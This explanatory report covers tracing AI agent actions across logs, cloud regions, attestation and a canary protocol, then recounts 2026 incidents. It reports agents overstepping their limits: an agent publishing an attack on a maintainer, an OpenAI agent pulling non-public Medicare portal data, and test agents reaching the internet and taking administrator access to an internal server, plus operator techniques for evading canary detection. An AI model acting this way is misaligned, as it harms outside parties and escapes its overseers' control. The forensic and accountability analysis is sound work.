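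The ledger needs to cover both the model and the outside world. In 14 further runs, the researchers made the runtime change any failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The record of model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the log. But the ledger had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. In the hotel-booking example, Singapore's record of the changed reservation would serve the same purpose.

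An operator who controls the ledger could falsify that too. If the model provider keeps a copy of each call, that copy offers a check. For the 84 runs in the strictest test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly.

These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and one operator controlled the whole environment. When the two logs belong to different companies, an auditor who finds a mismatch also has to decide which company to believe. Signatures would help. If Dublin signs each request and Singapore signs each reply, Singapore can prove that it received the request to release reservation 9026, even if Dublin's log doesn't contain it. If both companies leave out the release, comparing their logs won't reveal it, and the cancellation notice in São Paulo may be the only evidence of it.

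## Establishing the country and cloud region of each step

The logs in Dublin and Singapore can both record that an agent released reservation 9026 but not where the model ran or where the guest lives. An agent's action usually involves six places, and several companies choose them separately. Some of these places appear in a company's own records. To establish the others, an investigator has to rely on network addresses, reply times or signed statements from hardware, which differ greatly in reliability.

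### The six places in an agent's action

| Place | In the hotel-booking example | Who has a record of it | Why the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Toronto | The Dublin company, from her phone's network address | She may be travelling or hiding her address |
| Agent runtime | Dublin | The Dublin company and whoever rents it the server | Outsiders see only the address from which its traffic leaves |
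| Model inference (running the model to produce an output) | Frankfurt | The model provider | The operator's log may name only the region it called |
| Tool server | Singapore | The booking service | The Dublin company sees only a web address |
| Stored data | The reservation in Singapore, the agent's history in Dublin | Each company that stores some | Copies and backups may be elsewhere |
| Affected party | São Paulo | The booking service, from the guest's contact details | The details may be out of date |

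No single log holds all six. Joining the logs with a trace identifier helps only if each company also recorded its own location. OpenTelemetry's cloud region field describes the machine that produced the span. If a machine in Dublin recorded a span for a model call, the span would carry Dublin's region even though the model ran in Germany.

Data may be stored in one place and processed in another, so each location has to be established separately. On Google Cloud, the endpoint (the web address that receives calls to the model) determines where the model runs, but stored data stays in the location the customer chose, whichever endpoint they use. Google has a separate list of regions for agent runtimes, sessions and memory, so a customer can pick one country for the agent and another for the model. Knowing these locations does not settle which of them gives a state legal power over the action.

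### How a model call changes region

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a provider offers under a single name. Demand for models varies by the minute, so providers offer cross-region inference, which sends each call to a region with spare capacity. Suppose the Dublin company gets its model through Amazon Bedrock, a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

1. The runtime sends the call to Bedrock in the Ireland region and names an inference profile, which specifies the regions that may handle it.
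2. Bedrock picks one of those regions, in this case Frankfurt.
3. A machine in Frankfurt runs the model, and the output returns over AWS's own network.
4. AWS logs the call in Ireland, the source region.

AWS offers profiles limited to a geography, such as the EU, and global profiles that can use supported commercial regions worldwide. Global profiles cost about 10% less, so a company with no rule about location has a reason to choose them. Either kind can send a call to a region that the customer never enabled in its account.

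The `inferenceRegion` field in the CloudTrail log gives the region where the model ran. It is easy to miss because the entry also has an `awsRegion` field, which gives the region that recorded the event. In a sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the event was recorded in us-west-2 (Oregon), but the model ran in us-east-1 (Virginia).

Not every Bedrock customer has this record. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that CloudTrail logs inference calls to Bedrock's second endpoint only if the customer turns logging on and pays for it. The sample entry for that endpoint has no `inferenceRegion` field. For the first endpoint, the default log omits the content of calls, and customers can look back only 90 days unless they arrange longer storage.

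Prompts and outputs may be stored in a different country from the log entry. If AWS stores them to detect abuse, it stores them in the region that ran the model, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*. In the hotel-booking example, an investigator might therefore find the log entry in Ireland and the prompt in Germany.

### What customers can restrict

Customers can set rules that limit where calls go, but a rule written for ordinary cloud services may not restrict a global profile. When AWS checks permission for worldwide routing, it records the requested region as "unspecified". AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* warns that a rule forbidding a named region does not apply to that check. If the Dublin company forbade Oregon by name, a global profile could still send its calls there. A rule that permits only listed regions blocks global routing, unless someone adds "unspecified"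 to the list.

The endpoint a customer calls determines how narrowly Google limits where a request is processed. A multi-region endpoint keeps processing within the US or the EU. An endpoint for one location keeps it within that country or a wider area, depending on the model. For example, when a customer calls the German endpoint, some models run entirely in Germany, while others may run elsewhere in the EU. Google makes no promise about location for requests to a global endpoint, and Google Cloud told customers in December 2025 that they "can't control or know which region" receives such a request.

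Microsoft's Global deployments can process a call in any Azure region, its Data Zone deployments keep processing within a group of countries, and its Standard deployments keep it within one Azure geography. As of May 2026, Microsoft's EU zone included regions in Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members, and the company reserved the right to add regions without notice.

Hamamoto (2026), in *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?*, describes a manufacturer's IT manager who had assured colleagues that data in the zone stayed in Japan. In its September documentation, Microsoft promised only that processing would stay within "any Asia Pacific nation", and did not list the countries. Keeping processing in Japan required a narrower deployment, which offered fewer models. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Azure offered Anthropic's Claude models only through a US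 zone or global processing, with no European zone.

Azure's records are less clear than Bedrock's about where a call ran. Journey of the Geek's *Azure OpenAI Service* (2024) reports a response header that names the region of the customer's Azure resource, which may not be where the model ran. Microsoft's monitoring reference lists a "Region" field for usage figures but does not define it.

| Service | Tightest limit described above | Does the customer learn which region ran the model? |
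|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | One geography, when using cross-region inference | Yes on one endpoint; the sample entry for the other has no such field |
| Google Cloud | One country, for some models | Not with a global endpoint |
| Microsoft Azure | One Azure geography | Unclear from the documentation |

All of these are the provider's own statements. If the Dublin company uses an endpoint limited to Germany, it needs no log to tell a regulator where the model ran, but it has to rely on Google's promise.

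### What a network address reveals

Someone without access to these logs usually starts with an IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. IP geolocation looks up the address in a database that links blocks of addresses to places. Companies compile these databases from registration records, network operators' declarations and their own measurements.

Geolocation databases work better for homes than for the equipment that agents run on. *A Look at Router Geolocation in Public and Commercial Databases* (Gharaibeh, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tested four databases on about 16,600 addresses with known locations, all belonging to routers, the machines that forward internet traffic. The databases named the right country for about 78% to 89% of the addresses and did considerably worse on cities. Cloud servers differ from routers, but both can be hard to locate because the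 registered owner of an address may be based far from the machine.

Even a correct lookup may locate the wrong machine, for several reasons.

- Cloud exits: a company can run its agents in one region and send their outgoing traffic through a shared gateway in another. The booking service in Singapore would then see the gateway's address. Some cloud companies publish which addresses belong to which region, which is more reliable than a general database but still locates only the exit.
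- Content delivery networks: these networks answer requests for a website from servers in many cities, and all of those servers can share one IP address. The Dublin company might connect to a machine in Dublin that passes the request on to Singapore. Google's global model endpoint similarly ends the encrypted connection as close to the caller as possible, wherever the model runs.
- VPNs and other proxies: these replace the sender's address with their own. A user in Toronto can appear to be in Brazil.

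Proxy companies' claims about their servers' locations are unreliable. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) measured reply times from 2,269 proxy servers advertised as being in 222 countries and territories. At least a third were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. Geolocation databases tended to agree with the advertised locations. Reply times can expose a false location even when a server has changed how its address appears in a database, because signals have a maximum speed, so a quick reply can't have come from far away.

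### The delay bound

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about a third slower in glass, so a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The time a machine takes to reply therefore limits how far away it can be.

1. A verifier at a known place sends a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The machine signs the number with its private key and returns it.
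3. The verifier checks the signature and notes the time t, in milliseconds, between sending the number and receiving the reply.

The signal travelled to the machine and back, a distance of 2d, and in t milliseconds it can have covered at most 200t km. So

2d ≤ 200t, and therefore d ≤ 100t.

If a verifier in Frankfurt gets a signed reply after 12 ms, the signer is within 1,200 km. This rules out Singapore, more than 10,000 km away, and the United States. It doesn't establish that the signer is in Germany, because Dublin, London and Zurich are also within 1,200 km. A reply after 1 ms would put the signer within 100 km of Frankfurt, an area entirely inside Germany. The verifier can also repeat the test from several cities and keep only the area that is within range of all of them.

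The true distance is normally much shorter than the limit, because cables bend and signing takes time. If the verifier knew that signing took 2 of the 12 ms, the limit would fall to 1,000 km, but a dishonest machine could exaggerate its signing time, so it is safer to count the whole delay as travel. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a machine reached by radio could be farther away than the limit. A verifier who can't rule out radio links should use 150t, which gives 1,800 km for 12 ms.

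A machine can always wait before replying, so a slow reply doesn't show how far away it is. The timing test can therefore show that a signer is near Frankfurt, but it can't show directly that a signer is outside a particular country. The test also needs its own short exchange, because a three-second model call would only place the signer within 300,000 km, several times the circumference of the Earth.

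A relay without the key doesn't defeat the test. If a server in Frankfurt forwards the random number to a signer in Singapore, the signature takes at least 100 ms to come back. But if the provider keeps copies of the key in both cities, the Frankfurt server can sign at once while the model runs in Singapore. The 12 ms result then proves only that something holding the key is within 1,200 km.

Keeping the signing key in a chip that won't release it prevents copying, but the chip could still sign in Frankfurt while its machine sends the prompt to Singapore for processing. To connect the location to the model call, the verifier also needs evidence of what the machine is running.

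### Attestation with a location

Attestation is a signed statement, usually backed by hardware, about what software is running and sometimes where. A common version uses a security chip that contains a private key and a certificate from its manufacturer. As the machine starts, it sends the chip a hash of each piece of software before running it. A verifier then sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes. The verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

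The chip can sign a location in the same way, but it cannot sense where it is. The IETF's standard format for such signed statements, the *Entity Attestation Token* (RFC 9711), has a field for latitude and longitude. A signature over this field proves that a particular device reported the coordinates and that nobody altered them afterwards, but whether the coordinates are true depends on where the device got them.

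| Source of the location | Who vouches for it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A tag stored in the chip | The data centre's administrator | The administrator may be dishonest, or someone may move the machine |
| A satellite receiver | The receiver and its software | A transmitter can fake the signals, which are also weak indoors |
| A mobile network | The network's operator | It locates the modem, which may not be next to the server |
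| Delay measurements | The verifiers | The circle may include several countries |

NIST tried the first of these in *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (2015). An administrator put a location tag into each server's security chip, and the management software allowed a job to run only on servers with an approved tag. This prevents a customer's job from moving to the wrong country by accident. It protects less against the cloud company itself, because the company's staff assign the tags.

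Engineers have since written drafts on verifiable geofencing for the IETF's WIMSE group. A geofence is a rule that limits an activity to a defined area. The proposed design gives a program its identity credential only after checking hardware-signed evidence of the machine's software and location, so other services can get both facts from the credential. In the hotel-booking example, the booking service could accept a credential only if its evidence placed the runtime in Ireland.

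That would not cover the model in Frankfurt, which runs on another company's machine. The model provider would also have to attest to that machine and link the attestation to the particular call, perhaps by having the machine sign a hash of the prompt and output. The investigator would then know which attested machine handled the call, but would still be relying on whoever vouched for its location. An independent delay measurement would help check that location.

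### The tool sovereignty argument

After a step has run, these methods establish where it ran. In the European Law Blog article *Agentic Tool Sovereignty* (2025), Jones argues that agents also undermine control beforehand. The title refers to whether states and providers can keep lawful control over the tools that AI systems call across borders. Jones reasons that an agent chooses its tools while running, and each tool may send data to a different country. Nobody can therefore know before a run which countries it will involve, although many legal checks take place before a system goes into use.

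*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic*, a paper published by Stanford Law School, argues that the chain of actions is harder to see when an agent chooses its tools during a run. It also warns about dependence on models, clouds and data centres under foreign control.

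But an operator can establish in advance which countries its agents' direct calls can reach if it uses an allow-list, which names every tool the agents may call. Suppose the Dublin company's list has twelve tools, with servers in Ireland, Germany and Singapore. Nobody can predict which tool an agent will choose, but its direct calls can reach only those three countries. If the company wants to stay within the EU, it can check the list before launch and remove the tools hosted in Singapore. adamleonsmith's summary of *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly calls for limited catalogues of tools and for keeping versions of them.

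An allow-list works less well if one of the tools is a web browser or can run any command, because such a tool can contact almost any server. It also works less well if agents can find other companies' agents and hand them tasks. For these agents, Jones's argument holds unless something else limits where they can connect.

A region-locked gateway can limit the countries an agent's traffic reaches. The operator sends all of the agent's outgoing traffic through the gateway, which blocks destinations outside approved countries. It does this while the agent runs, unlike a rule that applies only when someone sets up a service. In August, InfoQ (2026) drew this distinction for Microsoft's model router, which picks a model for each request. Azure enforces the customer's policy on approved publishers when someone deploys the router, while Microsoft's separate AI gateway can apply rules as requests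 arrive. InfoQ also found no explanation of what the router does when no suitable model is available within the permitted zone.

The gateway needs the location of each destination. If it looks up IP addresses, it is subject to all the errors of geolocation, and it will record a foreign service as Irish if the service is behind a delivery network's server in Dublin. A list of approved services with contracts that fix their locations is more reliable, but it also prevents agents from using unreviewed services.

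Neither control applies beyond the first company. An approved Irish booking tool might send the reservation to a server in Singapore, which might use a mail service in the United States. The Dublin company could require its suppliers to name their own suppliers and report any changes, as companies already do for personal data, but it would have to rely on their answers. The tool sovereignty argument is strongest here, though ordinary software that calls the same tool has the same problem.

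The affected party's country is harder to determine in advance than any server's. The Dublin company could have learned from an allow-list that its agent might change records in Singapore, but not that the change would affect a guest in São Paulo, because that depended on the agent releasing reservation 9026 rather than another one.

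## Tracing an agent from the harm back to an account

Sometimes an affected party knows only the harm, because the agent carried no identifier and its operator is unknown or refuses to help. This happened in February 2026 to Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, when an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking him after the project rejected the agent's code. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, activity records showed that the agent published the article eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work. This was good evidence that a program was acting on its own, but it didn't reveal who ran it. The Decoder reported that the operator, who had switched between models from several providers, came forward in mid-February, but only anonymously.

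An investigator who can't count on a confession can follow records from one company to the next. If the agent is still active, the investigator can also plant a canary for it to read.

### Following the records

Suppose an unidentified agent keeps booking rooms at a guesthouse under invented names, and nobody arrives. An investigator could work back from the bookings as follows.

1. The booking platform looks up the account that made them and finds an email address, login times and network addresses.
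2. One address belongs to a cloud company, whose records show which customer was renting the server at that time.
3. The customer's payment details lead to a bank, which knows the cardholder.
4. Files on the server show which model provider the agent used. That provider's logs may contain the agent's instructions.

Each company will usually require legal process, such as a subpoena or a warrant, before it hands over customer data. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) asks US authorities for at least a subpoena for account details and a warrant for prompts and responses. It will preserve data for 90 days on request, and for another 90 if the authority asks again. But each request for data has to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and the guesthouse doesn't know which account that is. Private parties can serve civil requests under a separate procedure that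 OpenAI (2026) published in April.

This route can work for a single case, but it is slow because every incident needs its own investigation across several companies. The number of requests is already rising. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. These figures don't show how many requests concerned agents.

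### A warrant that started from a prompt

US investigators have already asked a model provider to find an account from the text of a conversation. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a case in which the administrator of child abuse websites told an undercover investigator about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses. The investigators quoted these in a warrant to OpenAI, which apparently replied with a spreadsheet of data.

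Pfefferkorn considered a false match highly unlikely, because the warrant covered only an account with one specific prompt and two long, specific responses. It is less clear how much the search helped, because investigators identified the suspect from details he had shared himself, according to Red Hot Cyber. Investigators also relied on the suspect having quoted the prompts, which most operators of harmful agents will not do.

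### The canary protocol

Chocron and colleagues' protocol avoids this dependence by having the investigator supply the text. An authorised party, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, makes the request on the victim's behalf. In the guesthouse case, the booking platform's abuse team could proceed as follows.

1. The team replies to one of the agent's bookings and includes an invented reference code, QK-7T4M19. This is the canary. The team notes that the agent received the message at 10:02:14.
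2. It sends the code and a time window, say 10:01 to 10:04, to every participating model provider, because it doesn't know which one the agent uses. The window allows for queues and for clocks that disagree.
3. Each provider searches the model inputs of all sessions active in that window. A session is a series of model calls that the provider records together, such as one conversation.
4. A provider that finds the code knows the session and the account behind it. It can warn or suspend the account itself, or return a ranked list of matches for investigation. The team does not see the content of unrelated sessions.

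The operator never has to cooperate. The narrow window also keeps the search manageable, because the work involved depends on how many sessions were active at the time rather than on the size of the whole log.

If the agent doesn't accept messages, the team has to guess where it will go next. An agent working through a list of guesthouses, for example, will probably open the next page on the list. The team can put a canary there, along with software that records when a visitor reads it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

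### Lexical and semantic canaries

The reference code is a lexical canary, a distinctive string that the provider finds by exact matching. It works only if the string reaches the model unchanged. Ordinary processing can alter or remove the string even when nobody is trying to hide. Speech recognition may transcribe the code incorrectly, and an agent may drop it when shortening a long conversation before sending it to the model.

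A semantic canary is a recognisable property of the content, such as its topic, tone or layout, that can survive rewording. The provider detects it with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the property. In a telephone call, one canary might be the caller sounding worried, and another the caller repeatedly returning to the price.

Many sessions contain a worried caller, so the protocol relies on a combination. The authorised party starts with a list of n candidate properties and secretly picks k of them at random. It works all k into the content that the agent will read. If K is this secret set and F is the set of properties the classifier finds in a session, the session counts as a match when

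|F ∩ K| ≥ m,

which means that at least m of the k chosen properties are present. With 30 candidates and k = 5, there are 142,506 possible sets. Setting m below k allows for properties that the classifier misses or that processing removes, but a lower m also lets in more sessions that match by chance.

The candidates must be neither very rare nor very common. Chocron and colleagues had a language model suggest properties, estimated how often each occurred in 500 ordinary items, and kept those in the middle of the range.

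### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings.

| Setting | Test material | Unmarked inputs used to count false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Twelve-turn synthetic conversations across 41 everyday scenarios, with 30 candidate writing patterns | About 180,000 |
| Web | 10,000 real English web pages to carry canaries, with 28 candidate properties | About 200,000 |
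| Cyber | An agent attempting 15 purpose-built hacking challenges, with the same 28 properties | 150 |

Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody filtered the input. The search recovered every reference code placed in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a hacking challenge. On web pages, recovery depended on whether the agent's software kept the part of the page that held the canary, and visible text survived better than hidden tags.

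For semantic canaries with k = 5, the weaker evasion came from an operator who didn't know the candidate list, and the stronger came from one who knew the list but not the secret choice.

| Setting | m | Marked inputs found, no evasion | Weaker evasion | Stronger evasion | Unmarked inputs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
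| Cyber | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The 19.2% for conversations is a serious weakness, because scams and harassment happen largely in conversation. In separate cyber tests with k = 7, the stronger kind of evasion reduced the share of challenges the agent solved from 31% to 9%. But Chocron and colleagues did not measure the effect on performance at the settings in the table, so it is unclear how much performance an operator would lose by escaping detection there.

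Some of the figures without evasion may be too favourable, because the marked web and cyber inputs were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more to work with. The researchers did not compare inputs of equal length. The cyber false-positive rate is also imprecise, since one false match among 150 sessions changes it by about 0.7 percentage points.

### The base-rate problem

A false-positive rate of 1.5% sounds low, but a large provider may have a huge number of sessions in the window and only one of them is the right one. The expected number of wrong matches is

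wrong matches = sessions in the window × false-positive rate.

With 100,000 sessions, a false-positive rate of 1.5% produces 1,500 wrong matches. The authorised party can use more canaries and a stricter threshold. At k = 9 and m = 6, the false-positive rate for conversations fell to 0.20%, which still gives about 200 wrong matches, and the chance of finding the right session fell to 79.0%. Even if the right session is among the matches, picking one at random would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

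If errors in different rounds are independent, repeating the test with a new secret set makes a wrong session much less likely to pass. A wrong session passes two rounds with probability 0.002 × 0.002, and the right one with probability 0.79 × 0.79.

| Rule | Chance of finding the right session | Expected wrong matches among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Match in one round | 79% | 200 |
| Match in both of two rounds | 62% | 0.4 |
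| Match in at least two of three rounds | 89% | 1.2 |

The rule in the last row seems the best compromise, because it finds the right session more often than a single round and leaves a list that a person can check in minutes. But assuming independence is optimistic, because a long conversation that contains many of the candidate properties may match one secret set after another.

The agent may also start a new session between rounds, in which case the provider has to compare accounts instead of sessions. Large customers are then more likely to be wrongly suspected. An account with 500 sessions in the window has about a 63% chance of at least one false match in a single round, and about a 40% chance of at least one in both of two rounds. The provider would have to correct for the size of each account before treating repeated matches as suspicious.

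Lexical canaries largely avoid this problem because a long random code is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session. If the operator is merely careless, one search may be enough.

The provider can also check its matches against what the victim saw. If the guesthouse received a booking for three people at 10:04, the right session should contain an output requesting that booking. This could shorten a list of 200 considerably if the log includes outputs and the operator's software did not reword them.

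### Why watermarks and fingerprints don't identify the account

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model adds to its output. In a common design, the software divides the vocabulary into two lists before the model generates each word and makes the model favour words from one list. A detector with access to the lists can check whether a text contains more favoured words than chance would explain. A model fingerprint is a characteristic of a model's responses, or a signal built into the model, that distinguishes it from other models.

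Watermarks and fingerprints can both suggest which model wrote the fake bookings. That would help the guesthouse choose which provider to contact. But thousands of accounts may use the same model, and only the provider's records connect a session to one of them. Chocron and colleagues explain that watermarks and fingerprints come out with the agent's text, whereas a canary goes into the agent's input and reaches the provider's log.

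A provider could in principle give every account its own watermark, but the detector would still need a reasonable amount of text. Many agent actions leave none, such as cancelling a reservation, which only changes a field in a database.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers a related case, in which a multi-agent system gives a harmful answer and neither logs nor agent identifiers are available. It presents a method for auditing such a system, but an outsider would still have to find out who operated it.

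### Whether there is a log to search

Chocron and colleagues did not test their protocol on a provider's live logs. They assume that the provider keeps inputs, outputs, times and accounts for a while and searches them honestly. The assumption of honesty is harder to accept when the provider is also the operator, as OpenAI was in July's intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

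The provider may not have the text, depending on the customer's contract. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Approved customers can have prompts and responses left out of the logs. In most regions outside the United States, customers who want their data stored locally must use a setting that leaves them out. A company that keeps its data in Singapore or Canada for legal reasons may therefore be harder to trace.

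Anthropic took a different position in June 2026, when it began requiring at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models. It called this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across several interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar option in September. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default for the models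 concerned as of November, but eligible customers could temporarily use them without retention for internal business applications.

These arrangements protect confidential data, but they leave the evidence with the operator. If the agent behind the fake bookings runs under one of them, the abuse team would need help from the company it is trying to identify. The automated monitoring could perhaps search for a canary, but both companies designed it to detect misuse rather than answer requests from outsiders. Alternatively, the provider could receive the canary in advance and check each call as it arrives, without storing anything. This would mean scanning every customer's traffic for text chosen by an outsider.

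Even where logs exist, the canary search has to finish before the 30 days run out, because an authority can't easily ask a provider to preserve an account's data until someone has identified the account.

The protocol cannot trace agents that run entirely on the operator's own machines. An operator can download an open-weight model, whose files are publicly available, and run it without calling a provider. The protocol still works when a hosting company runs such a model for its customers, because the company has accounts and can keep logs. Chocron and colleagues point out that even sophisticated attackers, including a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, have used hosted models. But an operator who expects an investigation has an obvious reason to run a weaker model locally, and will give up less capability by doing so as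 open-weight models improve.

### Protecting people from false accusation

A correct match identifies an account, but the account's owner may be another victim. Anthropic reports that some misuse of its models involved stolen business credentials. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes services that resell access to AI models, often using stolen tokens. If an agent ran on a stolen token, a canary search would lead to the company the token was stolen from.

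The canary can also reach the wrong session. If the guesthouse uses an AI assistant to summarise its mail, the assistant will read QK-7T4M19 too. If the abuse team puts a canary on a public page, it may appear in the logs of every agent that visited. Investigators therefore need a record of where they placed the canary and who else could have read it.

Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authorised requests, keep an auditable record of them, and have a person or a legal process review matches before anyone acts on them. They also say the threshold should depend on the consequences of a mistake. A provider might send an account a warning after one match, but require repeated matches and evidence of the harmful action before it suspends the account or discloses a name.

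People also need a way to object. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals, and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. These figures show that a provider acting on a large scale makes thousands of mistakes that only an appeal will correct. They don't give an error rate, because the bans did not come from canary searches and most of the people affected did not appeal.

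OpenAI normally notifies users before it gives their data to a government, which lets anyone wrongly identified object. But Chocron and colleagues' protocol keeps requests secret from the operator, who could otherwise change the agent's behaviour. One way to do both would be to keep the search secret while it runs and notify the account holder before the provider discloses a name.

### Misuse by governments

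A provider that can find the account behind a canary can also find everyone who discussed a given subject. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) warns that if OpenAI could locate one account from its prompt, it could probably list many accounts that entered the same prompt. The precedent is the geofence warrant, which police use to request data from a company on everyone who was in an area at a certain time. After Google began complying, geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. EFF, a digital rights group, urges AI companies to resist similar bulk orders for chatbot data.

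US law has only partly settled the matter. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from a company (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). Police therefore needed a valid warrant, but the court left lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant in the case was specific enough and had sufficient grounds (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*). Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn had predicted that courts would go on arguing about how the ruling applied to AI.

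An honest canary request is narrower than a geofence warrant, because the investigator gives the code to one agent and searches a few minutes of logs. But a government could put a code on a page about an upcoming protest and ask who had read it. Semantic canaries are riskier still, because the provider can't tell from the request alone whether "a worried person asking about immigration rules" is a set of planted properties or a description of people the government wants to find.

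Providers could require proof that the investigator planted the canary. For example, the investigator could register a hash of it with a transparency service beforehand and later show which agent received it. The provider could also count the matches first and refuse to continue if there were more than a few. Neither measure would stop a government that can order the provider to ignore its own rules. Whether a government can do that from abroad depends on jurisdiction.

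Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with geofence warrants. A model provider that stopped keeping prompts would protect its users in the same way, but the guesthouse would then have to go back to the booking platform's records, the cloud company and the bank.

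## How the agent incidents of 2026 were traced

In most of the agent incidents that came to light in 2026, the model's developer was also the operator, because the agents were working on the developer's own training or test tasks. The harm could therefore be traced to the developer without going through a customer's account. This still often took months, mainly because nobody had noticed the harm. The agents reached outside systems through wrong network settings, software flaws and public services that fetched pages for them.

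The most useful evidence was usually the transcript, a stored record of one agent's attempt at a task, containing the model's text, its tool calls and the replies. Only the developer had it. Victims had their own logs, and outsiders had whatever the agents left on public websites.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

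| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
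| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The evidence linking the incident to OpenAI came from the company's own records. OpenAI staff found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia began its investigation after reading the email.

OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public. It arrived at 2.42 am, and nobody saw it until a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. A weekend then passed before staff began testing whether the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

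Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the Medicare portal breach public in New York on 23 September. He complained that disclosure had taken far too long, Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later apologised to members of parliament and described new internal safeguards, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

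It is less certain what the agent saw. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. It said a review of its own records had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability, which established what an agent could have done, but it would need server logs from June to check what this one did. Those logs would have been twelve weeks old when staff first saw the email. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised too.

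### Hugging Face and OpenAI compare notes

Hugging Face noticed the intruder within days. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the intrusion in the week of 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

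Hugging Face had unusually complete records of the July 2026 attack. It had recovered the attacking agents' own logs from a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, according to its later timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but the recorded actions did not reveal who operated the agents. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the agents or whether a provider had hosted that model.

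OpenAI had been seeing other parts of the same activity for weeks without recognising them. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and exchanging messages through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied their software packages. OpenAI's technical report lists several early signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. They took the server offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later.

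OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people leading the July response did not know the significance of the message board. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI's report dates this to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on OpenAI's conference talk.

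The two investigations met four days after the announcement.

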